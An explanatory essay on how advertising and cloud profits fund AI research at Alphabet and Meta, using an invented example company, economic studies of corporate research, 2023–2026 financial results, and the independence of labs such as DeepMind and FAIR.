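# Who pays for AI research at large technology companies, and what acquisition does to a lab's independence

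## What it means to fund a research lab and for the lab to be independent

A few very large technology companies pay for much of the world's artificial intelligence (AI) research. Two of them, Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earn most of their revenue from advertising. Meta built its main research lab inside the company. Google built one lab, bought another, the London company DeepMind, and later merged the two. People often say that advertising sustains this research and that a lab loses its independence when a big company buys it. Each claim can be true or false, depending on what "sustains" and "independence" mean.

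When a team trains a model that predicts tomorrow's rainfall, somebody pays the researchers, the electricity bill and the builders of the data centre. Somebody also decides whether the team publishes its method, whether a weather service may use the model for free, and whether the team spends next year on rainfall or on a chatbot. Who pays is a question about a company's accounts, separate from the question of who controls these decisions.

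### Profit, cash and cross-subsidy

AI research requires salaries and buildings full of expensive chips, and companies account for these two costs very differently. For example, an invented company called Lantern runs a search site, sells advertising on it, and has an AI lab that sells nothing. In one year, advertisers pay Lantern $1,000 million. Running the site and selling the advertising costs $600 million, including $50 million for wear on servers bought in earlier years. The lab's salaries, electricity and other running costs come to $150 million.

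Operating profit is a business's revenue minus its running costs, including research, before interest, investment gains and tax. Lantern's is $1,000 million − $600 million − $150 million, or $250 million. The advertising business made $400 million and the lab lost $150 million. Lantern covered the lab's loss with the advertising profit. This is a cross-subsidy, in which one business's profit pays for another activity in the same company.

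In the same year Lantern builds a $300 million data centre, two thirds of it for the lab. This is capital expenditure, meaning spending on lasting assets, which for AI companies are mostly data centres, servers and chips. If the building opens on the last day of the year, it takes nothing off that year's operating profit. Accountants spread its cost over the years of use, so with a five-year life it will take $60 million off profit in each of the next five years. But Lantern pays the full $300 million this year. The business generated $250 million of cash. That is its $250 million of operating profit, plus $50 million of wear that was deducted from profit but took no cash this year, minus, say, $50 million of tax. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, so Lantern's is minus $50 million. Although Lantern is profitable, it must find that $50 million from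 savings, borrowing or new shares.

The lab therefore costs $150 million measured by running costs, but $350 million measured in cash. Free cash flow has no uniform definition, according to *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), written by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates company reporting. The staff also warn companies not to imply that free cash flow is money they can spend as they like, since many must make debt payments first.

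Labs also do useful work for the rest of the company, which complicates the accounts. Suppose Lantern's researchers build a model that picks better advertisements, and nobody charges the advertising business for it. The accounts then show the lab losing $150 million and the advertising business making more profit than it would alone, so part of the apparent subsidy is payment for a service.

### What "advertising sustains the research" can mean

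The statement that advertising funds a company's research can mean at least three things. It can mean that the company pays for the research out of its advertising profit, that the research would shrink if that profit fell, or that the company does the research to improve its advertising.

Payment is the easiest to show and proves the least, because money inside a company is interchangeable. Suppose Lantern starts renting out computers and earns $150 million from it, exactly what the lab costs to run. An executive could then truthfully say that computer rental pays for the lab, and a critic could just as truthfully say that advertising does. The payment claim therefore amounts to a claim about the share of the company's profit that comes from advertising.

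A claim that research depends on a source of money is a claim about what would happen without it, and a company's profits do not show whether it is true. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, made such a claim in a US court in April 2025, when the Justice Department wanted to force Google to share its search data with competitors. He testified that it was unclear how Google could go on funding innovation if it had to give its work away at marginal cost (Michigan Public, 2025). He was arguing against a penalty, so he had a strong incentive to make the link sound strong.

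Economists have looked for this kind of link in the oil industry, where an outside shock made it easier to see. In early 1986 the price of crude oil roughly halved in five months. Exxon responded by cutting its planned capital and exploration spending from $10.8 billion to about $8 billion, with reductions in every segment of the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon to Slash Spending; Oil Prices Blamed* (1986). Cheaper oil makes wells less worth drilling, so cuts in businesses unrelated to oil are more revealing. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, found that investment by oil companies' non-oil subsidiaries fell significantly relative to their industry medians. The cuts fell mainly on units that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before, as we would expect if those units depended on that money.

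In *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (1997), Schnure, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, challenged the finding by re-examining the same 26 companies. If a company had enough cash in 1985 and cut investment in 1986 only because cash ran short, its cash flow must have fallen by more than its investment did. Only twelve of the 26 met this condition. At six of the companies, cash flow had risen. DuPont's rose by more than $750 million in the year it cut capital expenditure by $309 million. Together the 26 companies held $31.5 billion in cash and liquid securities, over 25 percent more than a year earlier. Schnure concluded that the companies could easily have absorbed the loss of oil money, and that many were probably responding to worse prospects for their projects. The cash figures don't explain why the subsidised units took most of the cuts, but they show that a fall in one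 business's profit need not force a company with ample cash to cut another.

Both studies concern capital expenditure, and research spending may adjust more slowly. Hiring and training a research team takes years, so stopping and restarting is expensive. *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing* (Brown and Petersen, 2011) found that the firms most likely to have trouble raising money draw heavily on their cash reserves to keep research spending steady. Large firms have more options. *The Financing of Research and Development* (Hall, 2002) surveyed the evidence and found that large firms prefer to pay for research with their own money, but that it is far from clear that outside money costs them more. A bad year for advertising might therefore not affect research spending at Google or Meta. A lasting decline could have a different effect, but the oil studies offer little evidence about that because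 they deal with a single sudden shock.

A threat to advertising can increase research spending. NPR's *Can Google win the AI race without killing its cash cow?* (2026) describes a company that is spending heavily on AI because AI rivals are challenging its hold on search. In such a company, research spending could rise for years while advertising profit fell, and advertising would still fund the research.

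The purpose of a lab's research is a separate question. Lantern's accounts would look the same whether its lab studied rainfall or predicted which visitors would click on a shoe advertisement. Only the lab's work can show its purpose, and that work often serves both advertising and other purposes. A model that handles language well, for example, helps with translation and with matching advertisements to searches.

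### Five kinds of independence

An acquisition is the purchase of a company, and it gives the buyer legal control. Legal independence is one of five kinds that matter to a research lab.

- Legal control is the power to appoint and dismiss the people in charge. A lab whose founders hold most of the voting shares has it.
- Independence of budget means that no single payer can cut off the money. A lab living on an endowment has it, and a lab that asks its parent company for funds every year does not.
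- Choice of research questions belongs to a lab if its scientists can drop a chatbot project and start on proteins without asking anyone outside.
- Freedom to publish means that a scientist can send a paper to a journal without a company lawyer or product manager being able to stop it.
- A say over how results are used would let a lab refuse, for example, to have its model sold to an army.

A lab can keep one of these and lose another. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it gained legal control, but the purchase alone did not determine what DeepMind's scientists would work on or publish. Conversely, a start-up may never sell a share to a large company but rent all its computers from that company, on terms that would ruin the start-up if they changed. It has legal control but very little independence of budget. Some of the five also conflict. For example, a lab that publishes a model for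 anyone to download gives up most of its control over how people use it.

Legal control differs from the other four in one respect. An owner who gives a lab a free choice of questions or a generous budget can usually take them back, unless a contract or some other legal structure protects them. Without that protection, an acquired lab may lose them when the chief executive or the market changes.

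### What counts as serving science

Independence is valuable to a lab's staff for its own sake, but outsiders mostly care about the research the lab produces. Research serves scientific ends when it aims at knowledge that others can check and use. Three tests help to judge whether it does. The first is whether the lab describes its work in enough detail for outsiders to see what it did. The second is whether it releases the data and code they would need to repeat the work and build on it. The third is whether it works on questions whose answers matter to people outside the company. A lab may pass one test and fail another, for instance by publishing a paper that reports a model's impressive scores while keeping the model and its training data private.

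Research can have a practical motive and still advance science. The economist Richard Nelson wrote one of the founding papers on the economics of basic research in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) says he half-believed at the time that such research goes on with little interest in practical uses. Studying the history of the transistor changed his mind. At Bell Labs, the telephone company's laboratory, a device built by the physicist William Shockley's team worked in a way nobody had predicted, which prompted Shockley to do theoretical work that led to a Nobel Prize. Nelson argues that most modern science, including most university science, belongs to fields with practical aims, and he counts computer science among them. So research that improves advertising can also serve scientific ends, provided that the company shares the knowledge.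 Nelson still holds, as he did in 1959, that universities and public labs are generally better places for basic research because they customarily make their findings fully public.

### Why a company pays for research that others can copy

If a lab publishes its research, its parent company's competitors can read it too, so a profit-seeking company seems to have no reason to pay for it. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, a survey of the literature, stresses that the prospect of profit is a strong motive for invention and that inventors often work under great uncertainty. Neither point supports funding open-ended research.

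In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) argued that private firms will underinvest in research, most of all in the most basic research, and that governments or other bodies outside the profit system need to make up the difference. Nobody can predict what a project will find, and nobody will sell insurance against failure, because an insured researcher would have less reason to succeed. Firms also struggle to keep findings to themselves, since using a finding in a product reveals part of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Findings are hard to sell because buyers cannot judge what the information is worth before seeing it, and have no need to pay afterward. Finally, sharing information with one more user costs almost nothing, so society gains most if everyone has it free, but then the firm that paid for it earns no return. These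 problems are greatest for basic research because its main use is as raw material for other people's research.

Yet some companies do pay for basic research, and Nelson's 1959 paper offers a reason. A firm with "a broad technological base" (quoted in Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde's *Back to Basics*, 2019) can expect to find a use for a discovery whatever direction the research takes. Nelson's example was the chemist Wallace Carothers, whom Du Pont allowed to explore a new field with no particular product in view because it thought any breakthrough there would probably be valuable to the company. The work eventually produced nylon. Akcigit and colleagues tested the idea using 13,708 yearly observations of French firms from 2000 to 2006, and found that the share of research money going to basic research rises with the number of industries in which a firm operates. Breadth only partly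 solves Arrow's problem, however, because in their model firms still fail to capture 68 percent of the benefits that basic research spills over into other industries.

Large companies can also bear the risk of research more easily. Arrow noted that a large corporation running many projects, each small next to its revenue, in effect insures itself, because the successes pay for the failures. Spending $150 million of its $400 million advertising profit on a lab is a serious gamble for Lantern, but the same lab would be one bet among many for a company with a hundred times the profit. A company may also keep good scientists just to understand and use what scientists elsewhere discover, which economists call absorptive capacity.

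This suggests that a firm with large, secure profits will fund more research, and more of the open-ended kind. But Arrow's paper also contains an opposing argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers buy 100 − p units of a product at a price of p dollars, and that an invention cuts the cost of a unit from $60 to $10. Before the invention, a monopolist charges $80, sells 20 units and makes $400. Afterward, it does best to charge $55, sell 45 units and make $2,025, so the invention is worth $1,625 to it. Suppose instead that many competing firms sold the product at cost, for $60. An inventor could license the new method to them for $45 a unit. They would charge $55 and sell 45 units, and the inventor would collect the full $2,025. The invention is worth $400 less to the monopolist because it was already making $400. A company that already earns a lot from an old product gains less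 from a better one, because the new profit partly replaces the old.

Arrow's comparison assumes that only the monopolist can invent. If rivals can invent too, the monopolist could lose its old profit even if it does nothing, so it has much less reason to hold back. Google is now in something like this position. In late October 2026 its shares had their worst day since the company went public, and NPR asked whether it was caught in "the innovator's dilemma", the reluctance of a successful firm to back a technology that undercuts its main business.

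Evidence on corporate science in recent decades supports the case for secure profits more than the case against them. The economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, whose work Brookings summarises, attribute large firms' retreat from science mainly to tougher global competition and to firms running a narrower range of businesses. Nelson's argument would predict the effect of narrowing. The effect of competition doesn't contradict Arrow's arithmetic, which concerns inventions that replace what a firm already sells. Research on rainfall or proteins replaces nothing in a search company's business. On this reasoning, secure advertising profits could make a company generous towards research far from its core business but slow to release a product that answers people's questions without showing them advertisements.

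## How far advertising pays for Google's AI research

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports its results for three groups of businesses. Google Services includes search, YouTube, Android, maps, the app store and phones, and gets most of its revenue from advertising. Google Cloud rents computing power and AI models to other organisations and sells them software. Other Bets is a collection of smaller ventures, including the driverless-car company Waymo. Alphabet reports costs that belong to none of the three on a fourth line, Alphabet-level activities. These are mostly the costs of AI research shared across the company, including the development of its general AI models.

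### Where the profit comes from

Alphabet made an operating profit of $129.0 billion in 2025. Google Services earned $139.4 billion and Google Cloud $13.9 billion, while Other Bets lost $7.5 billion and Alphabet-level activities cost $16.8 billion. This is the same kind of cross-subsidy as Lantern's, but much larger and with two profitable businesses instead of one.

The balance between those two businesses has since changed quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Services made an operating profit of $39.2 billion (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, PPC Land, 2026). Cloud made $11.1 billion, more than three times its profit a year earlier (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Other Bets lost about $2.05 billion, according to a Japanese investment blog (Lounge Toritaro, *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】*,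 2026). Total operating profit was $40.6 billion, so Alphabet-level activities cost about $7.7 billion.

Operating profit or loss, in billions of dollars:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | 95.9 | 121.3 | 139.4 | 39.2 |
| Google Cloud | 1.7 | 6.1 | 13.9 | 11.1 |
| Other Bets | −4.1 | −4.4 | −7.5 | −2.1 |
| Alphabet-level activities | −9.2 | −10.5 | −16.8 | −7.7 |
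| Total | 84.3 | 112.4 | 129.0 | 40.6 |
| Services' share of the profit of Services and Cloud | 98% | 95% | 91% | 78% |

Google Services still earns most of the money, but its share of the combined profit of Services and Cloud fell from 98 percent in 2023 to 78 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Its profit grew throughout that period, though Cloud's grew much faster.

Advertising's share of Alphabet's revenue fell from about 73 percent in the first nine months of 2025 to 64 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Advertising brought in $82.0 billion of the $127.6 billion total that quarter, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). Alphabet's quarterly revenue grew by $25.2 billion in a year, with $15.6 billion of that coming from cloud and $7.8 billion from advertising.

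The cost of Alphabet-level activities rose by 82 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the combined profit of Services and Cloud rose by 57 percent. Spending on shared research probably grew even faster. Alphabet's *Financial Statements Glossary* explains that Alphabet-level activities also include most of the cost of the company's 2023 and 2024 job cuts and office closures, which raised the totals for those years. The jump in the third quarter of 2026 is harder to attribute to research, because this category can also include fines, and Alphabet had just recorded a $1.0 billion charge for two European ones.

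### What the segment figures leave out

Alphabet does not publish a profit figure for advertising. Google Services also sells subscriptions such as YouTube Premium, takes a share of app sales and makes phones, which brought in about 15 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If these businesses had the same profit margin as advertising, advertising earned about $33 billion that quarter, two thirds of the combined profit of Services and Cloud. If they made no profit, advertising earned all $39.2 billion of Services' profit, or 78 percent of the combined total. The same two assumptions give a range of roughly 78 to 91 percent for 2025. The true figures could fall below these ranges if app-store commissions are much more profitable than advertising.

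Shared costs add another uncertainty, because Services and Cloud use the same data centres and offices. Alphabet divides these costs between them, generally by usage, headcount or revenue. A different method would shift some profit from one to the other without changing either business.

The Alphabet-level line is also a poor measure of DeepMind's budget. It includes part of the cost of finance, legal and human resources departments, along with Alphabet's philanthropy, and it leaves out some research. According to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to regulators for the second quarter, the company spent $35.3 billion on research and development of all kinds in the first half of 2026, up from $27.4 billion a year earlier. That was about 15 percent of revenue in both periods. Alphabet-level activities cost only $11.2 billion in that half-year, so at least $24 billion of the research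 and development spending must have been charged to the individual businesses.

Most of that $24 billion pays engineers to develop particular products, such as the software that ranks search results. Google Services deducts its share of this cost before it reports profit. Advertising therefore covers the engineers who work on search and YouTube as an ordinary business cost, and its remaining profit helps pay for the shared AI research.

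### The cash for data centres

Operating profit reflects only a small part of what Alphabet now spends on data centres. In the third quarter of 2026 its businesses generated $42.3 billion of cash, but its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, more than twice as much as a year before. Free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, after minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter. Over the first nine months of the year, capital expenditure exceeded the cash from its businesses by about $4.8 billion.

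Research caused only part of this shortfall. In July, Alphabet paid $5.2 billion from its third-quarter cash to settle a European antitrust fine over its Android phone software. It also put $3.2 billion into inventory. Alphabet has not explained this growth in inventory, but it has begun selling complete systems of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and much of the inventory is probably hardware for those customers. The fine and the inventory together come to $8.4 billion, nearly as much as the shortfall. However, the main reason Alphabet could not absorb these payments was that its capital expenditure had risen by $27 billion in a year.

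Alphabet covered the gap by raising far more outside money than it needed. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion of new shares. In June it had already raised $49.6 billion after costs by selling ordinary shares and preferred shares that will later convert into ordinary ones. An affiliate of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway bought $10 billion of these shares. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), a report for Fortune, gives $84.8 billion for the June sale, but the company's filing is the better guide to what it received. The filing also records a programme to sell up to $40 billion of further shares, mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, but Alphabet had sold none of those by the end of June.

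Alphabet spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it bought back none, and its long-term debt more than doubled, from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion. One of the notes it has issued matures in 2126.

Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and securities it could readily sell at the end of June, almost twice as much as six months earlier, mostly because its shares in other companies had risen in value. It also spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions, most of it on the security company Wiz, and $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies. Like the oil companies Schnure studied, Alphabet has reserves that could fund its research for some time while its cash flow is negative.

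Gerut reports that Alphabet expects capital expenditure of about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. By comparison, its operations generated $127.1 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026.

### Research or computing for customers

Only part of this construction is for research. The data centres also run Google's search engine, store YouTube videos and serve Cloud's customers, and Alphabet does not publish a split. But there is strong evidence that paying customers will use much of the new capacity. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $567.7 billion in contracts it had not yet fulfilled, mostly for Google Cloud. The total includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, so not every customer is fully independent of Google.

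Alphabet has committed to $924.4 billion of purchases, including chips, servers, energy and video rights, and to $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started. It has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' costs for data centres and power equipment. If Google Cloud's customers bought less than Alphabet expects, Alphabet would still owe most of this money and would have to borrow or use profits from its other businesses to pay it. Alphabet might then be short of cash, even if its research labs had plenty of spare computers.

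When Alphabet's researchers train a model, the company counts the cost of the servers they use in its research line, Alphabet-level activities. But this charge reflects the wear on existing equipment, and Alphabet is buying equipment much faster than it wears out. Alphabet's depreciation, the accounting cost of that wear, was $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a sixth of its capital expenditure.

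The rest will reduce profits later, because Alphabet spreads the cost of a server over about six years. If it had spent the whole $51.4 billion on servers, that quarter's purchases would add about $8.6 billion a year to its costs for the next six years. The real amount will be smaller at first because part of the money went into buildings, which last much longer.

As with Lantern's lab, the cost of Google's shared research therefore depends on whether it is measured by running costs or by cash spent. Running costs were at most about $7.7 billion in the third quarter. The cash cost was higher, by an amount that depends on how many of the new machines researchers will use. If they were to use a quarter of them, a fraction invented for this example, their share of capital expenditure would be $12.8 billion, and the cash cost could approach $20 billion. If they were to use a tenth, it would be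 around $13 billion.

### Does advertising sustain the research?

Advertising still pays for Google's research, but Alphabet's accounts now also support the answer that Cloud pays for it. In 2025, Cloud's profit of $13.9 billion was too small to cover Alphabet-level activities, even before the losses of Other Bets. In the third quarter of 2026, its profit of $11.1 billion covered both, with about $1.4 billion left over. Lantern reached the same position when it started renting out computers.

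Cloud's profit depends partly on Google's AI research. Its customers buy access to Google's AI models, but Alphabet reports much of the cost of developing those models on the Alphabet-level line instead of in Cloud's results. If Alphabet had charged Cloud for the entire line, Cloud's third-quarter profit would have been about $3.5 billion instead of $11.1 billion. That would be unfair to Cloud, because Services uses the same models in search, but charging Cloud nothing overstates its profit.

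Whether the research would shrink without advertising is harder to judge. If advertising earned $33 billion in the third quarter, as estimated above, losing half of that profit would still have left Alphabet with an operating profit of about $24 billion after paying for all its research. But its cash shortfall would have grown from $9 billion to around $26 billion, before any tax savings, and it would have had to borrow more, sell more shares or slow its construction.

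On these figures, advertising money matters less for researchers' salaries than for the computers they will use in a few years. Alphabet describes advertising as its largest source of cash from operations. That cash also helps persuade investors to lend to Alphabet, so advertising supports even the construction it pays for with borrowed money. Losing all advertising revenue would do more damage than the segment figures suggest, because Google Services pays for much of the shared offices and data centres, and Cloud and the research labs would have to cover whatever costs Alphabet could not cut.

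Alphabet's research spending has not closely followed its advertising revenue recently. In the first half of 2026, advertising revenue was 15 percent higher than a year earlier, while total research and development spending rose by 29 percent and the cost of Alphabet-level activities by 75 percent. But advertising revenue was still growing, so these figures cannot show what Alphabet would do if that revenue fell.

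Alphabet is clearer about the purpose of the research, describing its central AI work as advanced research and "developing the frontier models that serve our businesses". Search is the largest of those businesses, and Pichai said in October 2026 that the company's AI investments were increasing the number of searches people make, Xinhua reported. Some of the research therefore serves advertising, but the same models also bring in money from Cloud customers and from subscribers to Google's AI services. Advertising profit may therefore pay for a model that makes its money back through Cloud.

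### The money that reaches DeepMind

DeepMind is a British company, so it has to publish its own accounts. These cover the lab more directly than Alphabet's do, but they need careful reading because DeepMind's income comes from other Alphabet companies. DeepMind made losses in its early years under Google.

The Lantern example can show what such a loss means. Suppose Lantern turns its lab into a separate company that costs $150 million a year to run. In the first year, Lantern lends the lab $150 million and pays it nothing for its work, so the lab reports a loss of $150 million and owes its parent the same amount. In the second year, Lantern buys the lab's research for $160 million, and the lab reports a profit of $10 million. The lab went from a loss to a profit only because the contract changed. It has the same scientists working on the same questions, and all its money still comes from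 Lantern.

If Lantern later cancels the loan, the lab's debt disappears, but nobody outside the group has paid for anything. In effect, Lantern gave the lab the money in the first year and recorded the gift later. The cancellation makes the lab's finances look healthier and removes a debt that Lantern could have used to put pressure on it. But the lab's budget is still not independent, because the lab needs Lantern's money the following year.

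DeepMind's profit or loss depends largely on the price that one Alphabet company agrees to pay another. A profit would therefore not show that its research had begun to pay for itself, and an early loss does not show that the research failed. Tax rules limit how freely related companies can set such prices, but the lab still has only one customer.

The British company's accounts have also covered less of the lab since 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own deep-learning lab, whose staff worked mostly in the United States. The accounts therefore include only part of Google DeepMind's costs.

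### Slower search growth and the antitrust case

Google's advertising business faces two threats, slower growth and the courts. Gerut reports that search revenue rose by 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third, when analysts had expected 15 percent. Alphabet's shares fell in late October, partly because investors worried that AI was hurting the business.

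By Alphabet's own measures, the slowdown came from clicks on ads, which grew by 13 percent in the second quarter and only 8 percent in the third. The average price advertisers paid per click rose by 3 percent and then by 4 percent. Multiplying the third-quarter increases (1.08 × 1.04) gives growth of about 12 percent, almost exactly the growth in revenue.

Yet Pichai said that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years. If he is right, people are searching more while their ad clicks grow more slowly. This could happen if AI-written answers were satisfying people before they reached an advertisement, or if more of the new searches were of a kind that advertisers don't want, such as questions about homework. The click figures don't show which explanation is right, and they also include ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the app store.

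The slowdown has not yet reduced the money available for research. Search brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, nearly $7 billion more than a year earlier. That increase is close to the quarterly cost of Alphabet-level activities, although Google must pay its partners and cover other expenses before any of it becomes profit. If search revenue stopped growing, Alphabet could still pay for its present research but would have more trouble paying for $300 billion of capital expenditure.

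The antitrust case threatened this funding more directly. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, in part by paying companies such as Apple to make it their default search engine. The Justice Department then asked the judge to force Google to sell its Chrome browser, stop making such payments and share its data with competitors. Google used Pichai's testimony about funding innovation to argue against these measures.

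Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 ruling on remedies in the Google search antitrust case was much milder than the Justice Department had sought. Google kept Chrome and could go on paying to be the default search engine. It could no longer sign exclusive contracts for its search engine or its Gemini AI app, and it had to give certain competitors some of its search data.

The limit on exclusive contracts could make the default position more expensive, since rivals can now bid for a place beside Google. Any increase would appear in Alphabet's traffic acquisition costs, its payments to the companies that send it users and the websites that carry its ads. So far there is no sign that these partners are getting a larger share of revenue. The payments came to $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 20 percent of advertising revenue, the same proportion as a year earlier. For search alone,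 Alphabet reported in the second quarter that the proportion had hardly changed.

Data sharing would work more slowly, because a competitor would need to receive the data, improve its search engine or chatbot, and then win users away before Google lost any advertising. Little of this could have happened by the autumn of 2026, and the ruling is unlikely to explain a sudden slowdown in clicks from one quarter to the next. Its effect on research funding may be larger in several years, if the competitors that benefit are AI companies that already draw people away from search.

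Fines have so far cost Alphabet more cash than the American remedies. At the end of June 2026, it had set aside $17.4 billion for fines and legal settlements, mostly European fines, and it paid $5.2 billion of that in July. The $17.4 billion is slightly more than Alphabet-level activities cost in all of 2025. Alphabet has enough reserves to pay a one-off fine without cutting research, but a lasting loss of search users would reduce its cash from advertising every year while its data centre bill is rising.

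## Meta's research lab and its advertising business

Meta depends on advertising much more than Alphabet does. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue, or 98 percent, compared with 64 percent at Alphabet. Meta built its Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, inside the company instead of buying it, so an acquisition cannot explain any independence FAIR has lost.

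### Where the money comes from

Meta reports results for two groups of businesses. Family of Apps includes Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and gets almost all its revenue from advertising. Reality Labs makes virtual-reality headsets and related products. Meta (2026) reported that Family of Apps made an operating profit of $23.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while Reality Labs lost $4.6 billion. Meta has no equivalent of the Alphabet-level line, so these two results include the cost of its AI research, and outsiders cannot tell how much FAIR costs.

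Meta publishes its total spending on research and development, which includes the cost of engineers who maintain its apps. In the second quarter it spent $21.7 billion, 67 percent more than a year earlier. That was 36 percent of revenue, compared with about 15 percent at Alphabet. Reality Labs' total costs hardly changed, so nearly all of the $8.7 billion increase must have come from Family of Apps, where advertising revenue covered it.

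Meta's headcount fell by 1 percent over the year, so the extra money did not go to a larger workforce. Share awards to staff cost $2.8 billion more than a year earlier across the whole company, and depreciation of buildings and equipment cost $2.0 billion more. Meta listed its payments to other companies for computing and for the use of their AI models among the main reasons for its higher third-quarter costs, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Operating Margin Halves as Costs Outpace Revenue Growth* (2026).

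The third-quarter results below come from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), except the earlier capital expenditure figure, which comes from Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

| Billions of dollars | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Total revenue | 51.2 | 64.6 |
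| Operating profit | 20.5 | 13.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | −2.1 |

Operating profit fell by 37 percent because of a legal settlement, not AI spending. In August, Meta settled a case with US state attorneys general over social media's effect on teenagers' mental health, and it recorded a $9.9 billion charge. Without the charge, operating profit would have been $22.9 billion, 11 percent higher than a year earlier.

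AI caused the fall in free cash flow. Meta's operations generated about $32.8 billion of cash, nearly $3 billion more than a year earlier, but its capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion. Meta will pay most of the settlement money over the next decade.

Alphabet's cloud profit could now cover its shared AI research, but Meta has no comparable source of profit. Its revenue from everything except advertising was $1.5 billion in the third quarter. If its advertising revenue fell by 25% and its costs stayed the same, its operating profit before the legal charge would fall from $22.9 billion to about $7 billion. Its cash shortfall would grow from $2 billion to about $18 billion, before any tax savings. Meta could still pay its researchers, but it would need a lot of outside money to keep building data centres at the present rate.

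Meta borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It bought back no shares in the first half of the year, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025. It held $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, much less than Alphabet's $242.5 billion. In January 2027 it plans to create a class of nonvoting shares, which it could use to pay for investment, acquisitions and staff. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls most of the votes, and the new shares would not change that.

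The courts may affect this money more than the advertising market does. Gerut reports that hours before Meta published its third-quarter results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. That is more than Meta spent on all its research and development in the second quarter. Meta plans to appeal.

### How research pays back through advertising

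Meta's advertising revenue depends on how many ads it shows and how much it charges for each. AI can raise both. Models that choose which posts and videos to show can keep people in the apps longer, so Meta can show them more ads. Other models predict who is likely to respond to each ad, which makes the ads worth more to advertisers.

Suppose a shoe seller makes $20 on each sale, and 1,000 showings of its ad lead to two sales. It can pay up to $40 for those showings without losing money. If a better model gets the ad to people who are 5 percent more likely to buy, the seller can pay up to $42. Meta sells ad space by auction, so when many sellers gain this way, they bid against one another and much of the extra $2 goes to Meta.

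In the third quarter of 2026, Meta showed 10 percent more ads than a year earlier and charged 14 percent more for each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Together, these increases account for nearly all of the 26 percent growth in ad revenue. Daily users grew by only 3 percent, so Meta showed each user about 7 percent more ads. Better recommendations could explain this if people spent more time in the apps, but Meta could also have shown more ads per minute, which takes no research.

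Meta has also published results for individual systems, and PPC Land reported Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025. Lattice, which replaces many small ad-ranking models with larger shared ones, raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by nearly 3 percent. Another new ranking model raised them by more than 2 percent on Instagram. Andromeda, which picks the candidate ads that the ranking models compare, improved the quality of ads on Facebook by 14 percent, by Meta's own measure.

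If a 3 percent gain in conversions raised Meta's advertising revenue by the same percentage, the company would earn an extra $1.5 billion a quarter. That would pay for a very large research team, which helps to explain why an advertising company hires so many AI scientists.

But the true gain could be much smaller. If a shoe seller wins a customer from another shoe seller that also advertises on Instagram, the second seller may cut its own advertising. In October 2026, Meta reported that businesses following its AI assistant's recommendations got nearly 5 percent more conversions and spent 9 percent more on ads than similar businesses that did not. But those businesses may already have been growing, and a comparison with similar firms cannot fully rule that out.

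These figures do not measure what any single research project earned. Meta did not specify how much of its revenue growth came from AI in general, and a ranking system combines years of work by many teams with ideas published by other companies and universities. FAIR's contribution is even harder to determine from these figures, because the engineers who work on ads have not belonged to the same organisation as FAIR since 2022.

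### FAIR from 2013 to 2025

Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and pioneer of neural networks, joined Facebook (now Meta) in December 2013 as FAIR's founding director, according to Fortune (2025). Facebook put unusually little pressure on him to develop profitable products. He later recalled that money "was clearly not going to be a problem", as *Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Researcher Goes Scorched Earth on Meta* (2026) reports.

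FAIR published its papers and released much of its software. Its best-known release is PyTorch, which became a standard tool for building neural networks in universities and companies. PyTorch helped outside researchers repeat and extend other people's work, and it also benefited Meta because new employees already knew how to use it.

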